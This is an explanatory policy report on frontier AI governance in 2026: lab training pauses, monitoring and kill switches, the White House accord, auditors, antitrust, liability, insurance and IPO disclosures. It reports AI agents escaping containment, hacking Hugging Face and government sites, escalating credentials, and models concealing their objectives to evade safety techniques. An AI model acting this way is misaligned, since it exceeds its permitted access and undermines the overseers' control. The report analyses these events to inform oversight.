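Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results. It produces much of an agent's skill, so stopping it is a real sacrifice. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI wrote that the stricter security brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Experts told Forlini that the computing for the investigation alone probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

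The new monitoring also has a running cost, because it uses roughly 20% as much computing as the job it monitors. A job that occupies 1,000 chips therefore needs the equivalent of about 200 more. A rival that skips the monitoring saves that money on every run. OpenAI can accept a single pause far more easily than a permanent disadvantage, but the monitoring may do more for safety than the pause.

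OpenAI has improved its monitoring and clarified when staff should pause an activity. It now aims for its automated monitors to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, OpenAI expects the teams on duty to pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is stricter than the framework as a whole because teams are expected to pause even when they are unsure whether the alarm is real.

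The system had its first serious test on 20 September, when an agent got out of a restricted training environment. The monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). This was much faster than in July, when the agents had been inside Hugging Face's systems for about a week before OpenAI's monitoring flagged anything. But the kill switch failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

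OpenAI announced the second pause on 25 September. Hours earlier, it had disclosed that its agents had gone beyond their instructions on federal government websites during the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Transluce, an outside evaluator, separately reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this. OpenAI promised to resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and it expected to have to pause again. It also decided to start a new training run, with more measures to align the model, instead of restarting the one in which the escape occurred.

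On 28 September OpenAI held back its GPT-6.1 Astra model. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reported that the model had become more persistent at completing tasks, but that OpenAI was not satisfied with how this balanced against unauthorized behaviour. The model "didn't quite meet the bar", said Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems. Shelving a nearly finished model is in one way better evidence of restraint than pausing a training run, since the company has already paid for the model and customers are waiting for it. The timing also helped OpenAI, which announced the delay one day before AI executives met President Trump to discuss the industry's responsibilities.

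On the same day, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-based argument used in aviation and nuclear engineering, though OpenAI called that standard "aspirational" for AI.

OpenAI made more changes in November and described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. It now trains frontier models without a live internet connection, and monitoring automatically stops a job if a model gets online. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) that OpenAI can also halt a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order.

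Four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, also began working inside the company to evaluate its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They include the evaluator that accused OpenAI's agents in September. The protocols cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. This should make it harder for a warning to stay with one team, as it did in May, although the groups are there at OpenAI's invitation.

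### The same summer at Anthropic

On 14 August, four days before OpenAI described its first pause, Anthropic published a 186-page report. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, Anthropic argued that a pause on its most capable models was unnecessary as long as it followed the safeguards in the report.

Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three in which its models reached real outside systems, 北京商报 reported. Axios distinguishes these cases from OpenAI's because someone had given Anthropic's models internet access by mistake, so they had not broken out. The distinction is fair, but it moves part of the blame from the models to the people who set up the tests. Two of the affected companies did not notice until Anthropic told them.

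Anthropic may have been right that its safeguards were better. It may also have been reluctant to lose ground while both companies were preparing to go public. Outsiders could not tell, because each company had applied its own standard to its own models and there was no common test. According to 北京商报, Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work, froze some of its reinforcement learning environments and paused non-essential training. If that is correct, Anthropic was slowing part of its work while maintaining that it did not need a pause.

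### What a self-imposed pause proves

OpenAI halted its most valuable training twice in about two months, kept its products running, and survived commercially. This shows that a large laboratory can interrupt its work without falling apart, which answers a common objection to a slowdown. It also gives future regulators a useful precedent, because a company that can halt a job in 35 seconds by its own choice could also do so if a regulator ordered it.

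It is less clear whether OpenAI would pause if doing so would seriously harm it. Both pauses followed incidents that had publicly embarrassed the company, and no rival took a decisive lead during either one. Its motives in September may also have been mixed. At a staff meeting that month, Sam Altman discussed a voluntary pause coordinated with rival labs. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, noted that OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A company short of computing power gives up less by pausing if it can use the idle chips to serve customers.

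Employees put some pressure on companies to keep their limits. Several senior safety staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety non-profit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left without the August pause. Losing skilled staff hurts a careless company, and it may be the only penalty that the company cannot waive. But employees can resign only over what they know about, and a company will depend on them less if its models do more of the research each month.

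Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving a lab enough time to meet a reasonable safety bar, and has no fixed length. By that standard, a short pause can succeed completely, but its value depends on the bar, which OpenAI sets. In September, the pause was to end once OpenAI judged that it was confident in its safeguards.

Astra shows how quickly such a decision can come. On 7 August, OpenAI could not rule out that the model was Critical. By 18 August, it was rewriting the framework that defined the term, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model was Critical and described the stronger safeguards for its release. Astra was on sale by 11 September. None of this necessarily broke the framework, which allows the company to go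 ahead once its safeguards are good enough, and OpenAI's changes since July have mostly made its rules stricter. But reaching the most serious threshold OpenAI had set delayed the model by about a month at most.

Freedman expects market pressure and the difficulty of verifying alignment from the inside to determine how long companies' self-imposed limits last. One of OpenAI's two pauses lasted two weeks and the other eleven days, while Scher and colleagues think a halt might need to last decades.

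## Can the industry police itself collectively?

In August 2026, OpenAI paused some of its training and Anthropic decided it did not need to, each applying its own rules. A group of companies could instead agree on one standard. Members could also warn each other about dangerous behaviour before it appears in their own models, send engineers to check each other's work, and punish a member that breaks the rules, usually by expelling it.

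The threat of expulsion deters a company from breaking an industry group's rules only if membership is worth more to the company than breaking them, even if the other members are certain to find out. Membership is not worth that much if the group offers only meetings and shared research, but it might be if the group controlled its members' access to insurance or chips.

### The Frontier Model Forum

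Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum is a non-profit that publishes guidance on testing models and supports safety research. In 2025, its members also agreed to tell each other in confidence about new ways to attack or misuse their models.

This kind of sharing is easy to sustain because every member gains from it. If one company finds a trick that makes models help with bioweapons, its rivals' models are probably vulnerable too, and an attack through any of them would hurt the whole industry. A slowdown is harder to sustain because a developer can profit by continuing while its rivals hold back. The Forum has no legal power to inspect a laboratory, fine a company or stop a training run. It also has no power over companies outside it, such as SpaceX, which owns xAI, or the Chinese developers.

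### An agreement to slow down may be illegal

If the six members agreed to train no larger models for a year, they might violate Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, which forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some agreements between rivals automatically, including most agreements to fix prices or limit output. They judge others by the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits to it. A joint delay of better products looks a lot like a limit on output, although a court might apply the rule of reason to a narrower safety standard.

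Two old antitrust cases suggest that AI developers could break the law by agreeing among themselves to delay superintelligence. In 1969, the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled by agreeing not to do so. AI developers would be delaying a dangerous technology rather than a safety technology, but that better motive might not protect them in court. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception.

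A company that commits a criminal violation of U.S. antitrust law can be fined $100 million, and sometimes more. Its executives can go to prison, and private plaintiffs can sue for three times their losses. An administration that wanted a slowdown would be unlikely to prosecute companies for agreeing to one, but a customer could still sue.

Without an antitrust exemption, any developer can decide on its own to slow down, and developers can lobby together for a law that slows them all. They can also share security information, which the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said in 2014 should not normally raise antitrust concerns. Congress could give them a legal defence for an agreement to slow down, as it did in the Defense Production Act for voluntary agreements that the government sponsors. Medical suppliers used that provision during the Covid-19 pandemic. Even a joint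 slowdown that companies monitored and enforced entirely by themselves would therefore need the government's permission to be legally safe.

### The White House accord

The industry made its most prominent collective promise on 29 September 2026, in a document known both as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and as the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. The signatories were President Trump, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and Elon Musk for xAI (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean all AI, so the accord is not specifically about systems that far exceed humans.

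The idea for the pact came from one of the companies it covers. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reported that Zuckerberg began thinking about it at a state dinner for Xi Jinping the week before. He then sent round a draft, and Huang gathered support (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the White House lunch, but neither company signed. Two weeks later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, called for "real and effective safety standards" (AFP, 2026, *Microsoft's Brad Smith calls for 'real and effective' AI safety standards*).

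Microsoft and Amazon belong to the Forum but not the accord, while SpaceX and Nvidia belong to the accord but not the Forum. Getting SpaceX to sign was an achievement, since it was conspicuously missing from the July letter.

The accord is worded mainly as a recommendation. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that, under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish four layers of controls and audits. The signatories also committed to these steps whether or not they become law. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) described the layers as mandatory, but the accord creates no new legal duties.

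The first layer is internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. It makes sense to start with training, because OpenAI's agents escaped during internal work. The text lists "areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", but not automated AI research, which was the subject of the employees' letter. Companies should also make sure their models do not hack into systems or gain access in unintended ways. This clause is the easiest for an outsider to check, since a hacked company may notice and complain.

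The second layer is an internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether problems get fixed. On the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026). A team in that position needs the authority to stop a project. The companies agreed to "empower" their teams but did not specify any powers.

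The third layer is an independent external auditor or evaluator, who assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", but the company decides what is intended. The company had chosen not to monitor the model that escaped from OpenAI, so an auditor could have found OpenAI's monitoring operating as intended during the escape.

The fourth layer is an independent committee of the company's board, which receives reports from the teams and the auditors and makes sure the company fixes any problems. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, which the Forum cannot do. But they are responsible to the company, and at Meta the chief executive controls most of the shareholders' votes and can replace the directors.

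None of the four layers sets a level of capability at which a company must stop training or withhold a model, so all six signatories could comply without slowing down. They also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and left open turning the four steps into law. Those meetings could produce a shared rule about when to stop, if antitrust law allows it.

The accord has no penalty either. The White House announced no enforcement mechanism (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that about ten people would watch over it. A company that publicly and falsely claimed to have kept the accord might face a consumer protection case, but it would be hard to prove that its controls were not "robust".

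### The dates agreed in December

On 3 December, the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, met the six companies and agreed on dates. The table lists the dates reported in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* and Stan's (2026) *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, along with the main points each commitment leaves open.

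| Date | Commitment | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Whether the team can stop a project |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | Who qualifies, what the auditor can see and when the audit must end |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls | How soon all the controls must work |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place | Whether the six companies' standards will match |
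| 31 January 2027 | Try to have a committee of independent directors check whether the company is keeping the accord | What follows if the committee finds a breach |

The deadlines are useful because outsiders can ask each company in January who its auditor is. But a company can meet every deadline without completing an audit. If it hires its auditor on December 31, the auditor will have only a month before the board committee is due to meet, so the committee's first review may rely mostly on what the company's staff tell it.

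### The case for the accord and against it

Trump argued that the companies understand they have to police themselves and that outsiders would struggle to inspect such complex models. He expects the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA to catch people who misuse AI. He also described AI as a race with China in which there is no second place. His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that advances in technology had made an earlier congressional report on AI outdated and that consensus was "elusive".

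Johnson had a point about speed. The accord went from a dinner conversation to six signatures in about a week, while Congress was at an impasse. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) considered the accord in many ways a positive step that left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. The companies had already adopted or promised some of its measures, so it probably matters most for the signatories that had done least.

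Trump's point about complexity is weaker. The external auditors in the accord can do their job only if outsiders can understand the models, and in that case government inspectors with the same skills and access could understand them too.

Wheeler (2026) objects in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* that the companies can still define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was sceptical of putting "so much faith in self-policing", and that incidents like the summer's hacks would have greater consequences as models improve. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center said that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the dynamics of the race could reduce the risks.

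Pascal is right that the accord barely changes the race. It has no penalty, so it gives developers in a prisoner's dilemma no reason to hold back. In an assurance game, where developers would hold back if they were confident their rivals would too, outside auditors could in principle provide that confidence. But these auditors report to the board of the company they audit, so Anthropic will learn nothing from OpenAI's auditor unless OpenAI chooses to share the findings.

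Companies often regulate themselves because they fear that the government will otherwise do it. On the day of the signing, Trump promised to "never stifle" AI's growth. The clause about future laws formally preserves the threat of regulation, but the signatories had little reason to expect him to carry it out.

### Who pays the auditor?

When a company chooses and pays its auditor, the auditor has a reason to please the company, because a harsh report may lead it to hire someone else next year. Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Two developers could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality. Desai's firm sells AI audits and would benefit from stricter requirements, but there is good evidence that the problem is real.

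The economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a remedy in Gujarat, India, where industrial plants hired private auditors to measure their pollution (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in their smoke, but 59% did. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution.

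AI developers could copy much of this without a new law. The six signatories could pay into a common fund, and the task force or an industry body could assign the auditors. Rechecking the audits would be harder for AI than for a chimney, which a second inspector can measure again, because two auditors may reasonably disagree about whether a model is aligned. Desai recommends defined criteria and independent review of the auditors' work, which would at least expose such disagreements. Others would go further and have the government license the verifiers.

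An independent auditor can do little without access. One of the models that broke into Hugging Face was a research prototype, so an auditor who examined only products would never have seen it. To check the accord's first layer, an auditor would need to see training runs, internal incident reports and a full list of the models in use, including those the company had decided not to monitor. Desai adds that the auditor must be able to stand by an unwelcome finding if the company disputes it or tries to narrow the scope of the audit.

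Under the fourth layer, the auditor reports to the board, and the accord does not require the company to publish the reports. Publishing them in full would be unwise, since it could show attackers where the weaknesses are. But a company could publish the auditor's name and commercial ties, what the audit covered and left out, the main findings, and any findings it rejects. Readers could then tell a thorough audit from a narrow one.

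### Tools that need a willing company

Better technology could make an auditor's work easier. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty techniques for governing AI at inference, when a trained model is running. Some monitor what the model does, some verify claims about it, and others enforce rules on its use. For fifteen of the twenty, a major provider already uses the underlying technology commercially. A second rater independently checked seven of the ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

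The ratings support self-regulation less than they seem to, because they depend on who is trying to cheat. Ansari finds the techniques ready only when the company running the model cooperates and the user trying to get around them has low or medium capability. A company that did not cooperate could lie about which model it was running. None of the techniques is adequate against a deployer with the resources of a state. Anyone who can fine-tune a model (train it further) can also remove the controls built into it. When an industry regulates itself, the company operating these controls is also the one they are supposed to restrain.

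Ansari maps the techniques to four scenarios: domestic regulation, agreements between states, industry self-regulation, and governance by marketplaces and platforms. How strong self-regulation looks depends partly on how it is defined. Many people would call it self-regulation when a cloud provider cuts off a reckless developer, because a private company is enforcing a private rule. Ansari instead treats cloud providers as intermediaries and places them in the marketplace scenario, which removes from self-regulation some of the private companies best able to punish a developer. A private body backed by a public regulator is also hard to classify, and one of the most successful examples of industry policing was a body of this kind.

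### What happened in chemicals and nuclear power

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. American chemical companies worried about their reputation and new laws, and by the end of the decade their trade association had launched a programme called Responsible Care. Members had to adopt codes of practice, including codes on preventing pollution and running plants safely. In its early years, the programme had no outside verification and no explicit penalties for members that did not meet the codes, so its written terms were weaker than those of the White House accord, which includes an external auditor.

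In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether companies polluted less after joining Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program. They used the federal inventory of toxic emissions to follow about 3,600 plants from 1987 to 1996, weighting each chemical by its toxicity and comparing each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to join. After joining, members improved no faster than non-members, and by some measures more slowly.

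King and Lenox could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways the data did not capture. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried further to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), and their result was worse for the programme. They estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% relative to comparable plants outside it. Companies that polluted heavily could apparently use the programme's good reputation to avoid scrutiny. The association later required outside certification.

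Researchers could discover this only because a law required plants both inside and outside the programme to report their emissions. No comparable public inventory covers what happens inside AI laboratories, so an accord could fail for years while appearing to work.

The nuclear industry policed itself better. After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). It sends teams of experienced engineers, some of them from other companies, to inspect each plant about every two years. INPO grades the plants and keeps its reports confidential, but chief executives learn how their plants compare with everyone else's. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees writes that the embarrassment of getting a bad grade in front of their peers gives executives a powerful motive to improve.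 The title refers to the industry's belief that one more serious accident anywhere could close every plant in the country.

Emergency shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to fewer than one a year by the end of the 1990s, and reactors spent far more of their time producing electricity. Not all of this improvement was due to INPO, because federal rules also became stricter after the accident. INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the lid of the reactor vessel, which neither INPO nor the government's inspectors had noticed.

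Embarrassment was not always enough to make managers change. INPO criticised the managers of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without much effect. In 1987, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and top executives left. Rees calls the commission the "gorilla" in INPO's closet. Managers listened to INPO partly because the commission could close their plants.

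The industry's mutual insurer required plants to belong to INPO and considered their INPO grades when setting premiums, so a plant expelled from INPO would have risked losing its insurance and therefore its ability to operate. Federal law also makes every reactor operator contribute if an accident at any plant causes very large losses, which gives each company a financial stake in safety at the others' plants.

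AI developers have some of the same reasons to care about each other's conduct, since a disaster at one could bring strict rules for all. But they compete for the same customers, while most electricity companies in INPO's early years were regional monopolies that lost nothing by helping each other. INPO's task was also easier because it asked its members to run their reactors more carefully, which often made them more profitable. It never had to persuade them to stop building something their rivals might build first.

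## Can lawsuits, insurers and investors restrain developers?

A nuclear plant that INPO expelled risked losing its insurance. Insurers, investors and customers can also make recklessness expensive for AI developers, and people harmed by a developer can sue it.

Victims can sue a developer after it causes harm, and a developer that expects to pay damages has a reason to be careful. Under negligence, the usual rule, the victim must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, while under strict liability the company pays however careful it was. Insurers can act before any harm occurs. An insurer that would have to pay for a disaster wants to know how likely one is, so it may inspect the company, raise its premium or refuse to cover it. Investors can sell their shares, and customers can buy from a competitor.

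Lawsuits can also expose what happens inside a company, because American courts can force a defendant to hand over documents and its executives to testify. A court can order a company to stop an activity, and some states have sued to halt AI development. But most plaintiffs seek money, and they can't collect more than the company has.

### When the harm is larger than the company

Suppose a developer has assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion. A court cannot collect more than the developer owns, so the developer's expected liability is at most $1 billion, a hundredth of the expected harm. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay in full for the harm it causes.

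The developer will therefore undervalue precautions:

| Precaution | Fall in expected harm | Fall in expected liability |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the risk completely | $100 billion | $1 billion |
| Halve the chance of the disaster | $50 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Limit the harm to $1 trillion | $90 billion | $0 |

If halving the chance of the disaster cost $5 billion, the public would gain ten times the cost, but the developer would lose money. Liability also gives the developer no reason to reduce the harm the disaster would cause, unless it can bring that harm below $100 billion.

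The assets in this example are realistic. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand when it filed to go public, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Shareholders can lose more than a company's cash, since a ruinous judgment also destroys the value of its future profits. But the owners of a company worth $1 trillion would still expect to lose only $10 billion, a tenth of the expected harm.

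If humans permanently lose control of a superintelligence, no court will be left to award damages, so the developer's expected liability for that outcome is zero, however strict the law is.

### Charging for near misses

LawAI's *Insuring Emerging Risks From AI* recommends strict liability for some AI harms, compulsory insurance for some uses of AI, and larger punitive damages (payments beyond compensation for the victim's loss) to address uninsurable catastrophes. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil developed the argument for such damages in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which holds that courts cannot make a developer pay after the worst catastrophes, so they should charge it for the risk when similar conduct causes a smaller harm.

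Suppose a careless practice has a 0.01% chance of causing the $10 trillion disaster and a 10% chance of causing a near miss. The expected harm from the disaster is $1 billion. If courts charge the developer $10 billion for a near miss, its expected payment is also $1 billion, which gives it the right incentive to be careful.

With the original 1% chance of disaster, the charge for a near miss would have to be about $1 trillion, ten times what the developer owns. If courts took all of the developer's $100 billion in assets after either event, its expected liability would be 11% of that, or $11 billion. This is eleven times what it would expect to pay under ordinary liability, but only about a ninth of the expected harm. Punitive damages can therefore correct a developer's incentives much better when the risk of catastrophe is small than when it is large.

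American law makes such charges difficult. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation would rarely be constitutional, and near misses in AI often do little damage. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) describes an intrusion during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests in which a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. If a similar intrusion cost the victim $5 million, a court could probably add no more than about $45 million in punitive damages.

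A jury would also have to decide how close the incident came to a catastrophe. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models in these tests had tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond their tasks, so it would presumably deny that the incident was a near miss.

Heavy charges for near misses could also encourage companies to hide them. Fear of lawsuits has had a similar effect in cybersecurity. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field and found that lawyers often discouraged investigators from writing reports on data breaches, in case plaintiffs obtained them. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026), Anthropic already complains that regulators have used its disclosures to justify scrutinizing it more closely than its less transparent competitors.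 Courts could charge for near misses more safely if the law also required developers to report them and punished concealment severely.

### When insurance makes a company safer

Insurance can make a company more careless because someone else will pay for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite this problem. Trout works for an AI insurer, which did not fund the research but could benefit from his recommendation of compulsory insurance.

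Insurers can help most where other pressures on a company are weak. Trout sees more scope for them in catastrophes that harm outsiders than in small accidents or accidents involving a company's own products, since customers already avoid dangerous products. Insurers might correct several problems in frontier AI. Developers may be unable to pay for the harm they cause, and they are racing for market share. They underinvest in safety research because it is expensive and their rivals share the benefits. Their founders also tend to be overconfident.

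An insurer then has to push the developer to reduce risk. It can leave part of any loss with the developer, inspect its work, insist on safety standards and refuse claims if the developer breaks them. It can also charge according to risk. If a developer buys $50 billion of cover and has a 1% chance each year of a disaster that uses all of it, the insurer has to charge at least $500 million a year to break even. Halving the risk would save the developer $250 million a year. Managers might act to save that much even if they would ignore a small chance of ruin.

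But some insurers have tried to win customers by setting premiums too low, or have encouraged companies to comply superficially and hide information. Trout finds that the outcome depends on the kind of company, risk and insurer, and on the structure of the insurance market. For frontier AI, he proposes a single specialized insurer for a few major developers, covering the catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned jointly by the developers. Since they would pay for each other's disasters, they would have a reason to insist on each other's safety. With no competing insurer, a developer could not shop around for one with lower standards.

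Trout does not expect such an insurer to appear unless governments make cover compulsory. He would also ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the company they insure, because a developer could use one to avoid outside scrutiny. A developer that dislikes its insurer's conditions can go without cover if it is voluntary. Compulsory cover makes an insurer's refusal work like the refusal of a licence, but only because the government will stop an uninsured developer from operating.

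Compulsory insurance would raise the limit on what victims can collect but not remove it. For the developer in the example, a $50 billion policy would raise the limit from $100 billion to $150 billion, or 1.5% of the harm. The insurer would also struggle to price the policy, because it would have only a handful of customers with similar technology and no past catastrophes to learn from. Car insurers, by contrast, have records of millions of mostly unrelated accidents.

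### The nuclear precedent

Nuclear power shows that insurers can cover a dangerous industry with few companies to insure. In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), Trout proposed copying the nuclear industry's rules, which make one company liable and require it to buy insurance. He expected insurers to model the risks, monitor developers and advise them on prevention, but he did not consider this a substitute for regulation.

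Private insurers have never covered more than a small part of the risk of a nuclear accident. When Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, insurers were willing to provide $60 million of cover for a nuclear plant. Congress promised another $500 million of public money and capped the industry's liability at the combined $560 million.

From 1975, Congress gradually replaced the public money with payments from the industry. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, each plant site has had $500 million of private insurance since 2024. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor, or $15 billion altogether. The contributions required by law are therefore about 30 times as large as the private insurance. Congress would have to decide how to pay for any costs above the two combined.

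Even $15.5 billion might not cover a severe nuclear accident. In 2016, Japan's government estimated that the Fukushima disaster would cost 21.5 trillion yen, nearly $190 billion at the time, including work on the plant. The $10 trillion disaster in the example would cost more than 600 times the $15.5 billion of American cover. Anthropic has told investors that "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate" may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*).

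### Do customers punish recklessness?

Companies that buy AI have good reason to avoid a developer whose models might hack them. Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* lists the loss of business customers' trust among the ways a safety failure could hurt investors, along with lawsuits, regulation, security costs and slower releases.

OpenAI's sales in September 2026 suggest this pressure is weak. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and OpenAI had rated its new model, GPT-6 Astra, Critical for cybersecurity. Soon after its release, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by the payments company Ramp, compared with about 8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). On OpenRouter, which gives software developers access to many models, users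 spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. Some customers may have been concerned about the break-in but reassured by OpenAI's pause and stricter controls. If others left, demand for Astra more than made up for their departure.

After Astra's success, some investors considering Anthropic's shares began to question the company's lead, though others thought it was secure. Within a week of Amodei's call for slower progress, Anthropic was considering a new model to counter OpenAI's momentum, while still evaluating the model's safety. It released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. OpenAI had put off its own listing, and Sam Altman said that concerns about AI safety made 2026 the wrong year for it.

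### What Anthropic told its investors

Before a company sells shares to the American public, it has to publish a prospectus that explains its business and its risks. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of its 335 pages covered risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's. Anthropic warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and acknowledged that people inside the company shared this concern. It also wrote that its models were getting better at evading some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so the company might become less able to measure their alignment.

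Anthropic had issued similar warnings for years, which had helped its reputation as the careful developer. The website The State of AI points out that a prospectus is different because a company is legally liable for what it tells investors there. This makes the prospectus warnings better evidence of what Anthropic's managers believe. But they also protect Anthropic, since investors who have read about a danger cannot easily claim later that the company hid it. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down by mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating most alignment problems as ordinary ones.

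Anthropic also told investors that its success depends largely on developing the most capable models, and that the models' capabilities may advance faster than its safety measures. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic's core plan is recursive self-improvement, and the company expects to lose to its rivals without it.

A developer still has bills to pay during a pause. Mills put Anthropic's computing commitments at $750 billion, about eleven years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. Some contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand, and missing certain obligations could put Anthropic in default on others. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, recommends that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before approving a launch. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could probably survive such a delay. Its managers may worry more about losing customers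 to a rival in the meantime.

Anthropic's shareholders have little power to force a release. The Long-Term Benefit Trust has the right to elect most of the board, and according to Mowshowitz the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* reported that Anthropic warned that shareholders might find it difficult to replace directors and managers. That difficulty protects managers whether they want to delay a model or release one too early. Sharma notes that outside shareholders can go to court to enforce the trust's rules only if they have held at least 10% of the relevant votes for a year and keep that stake throughout the case.

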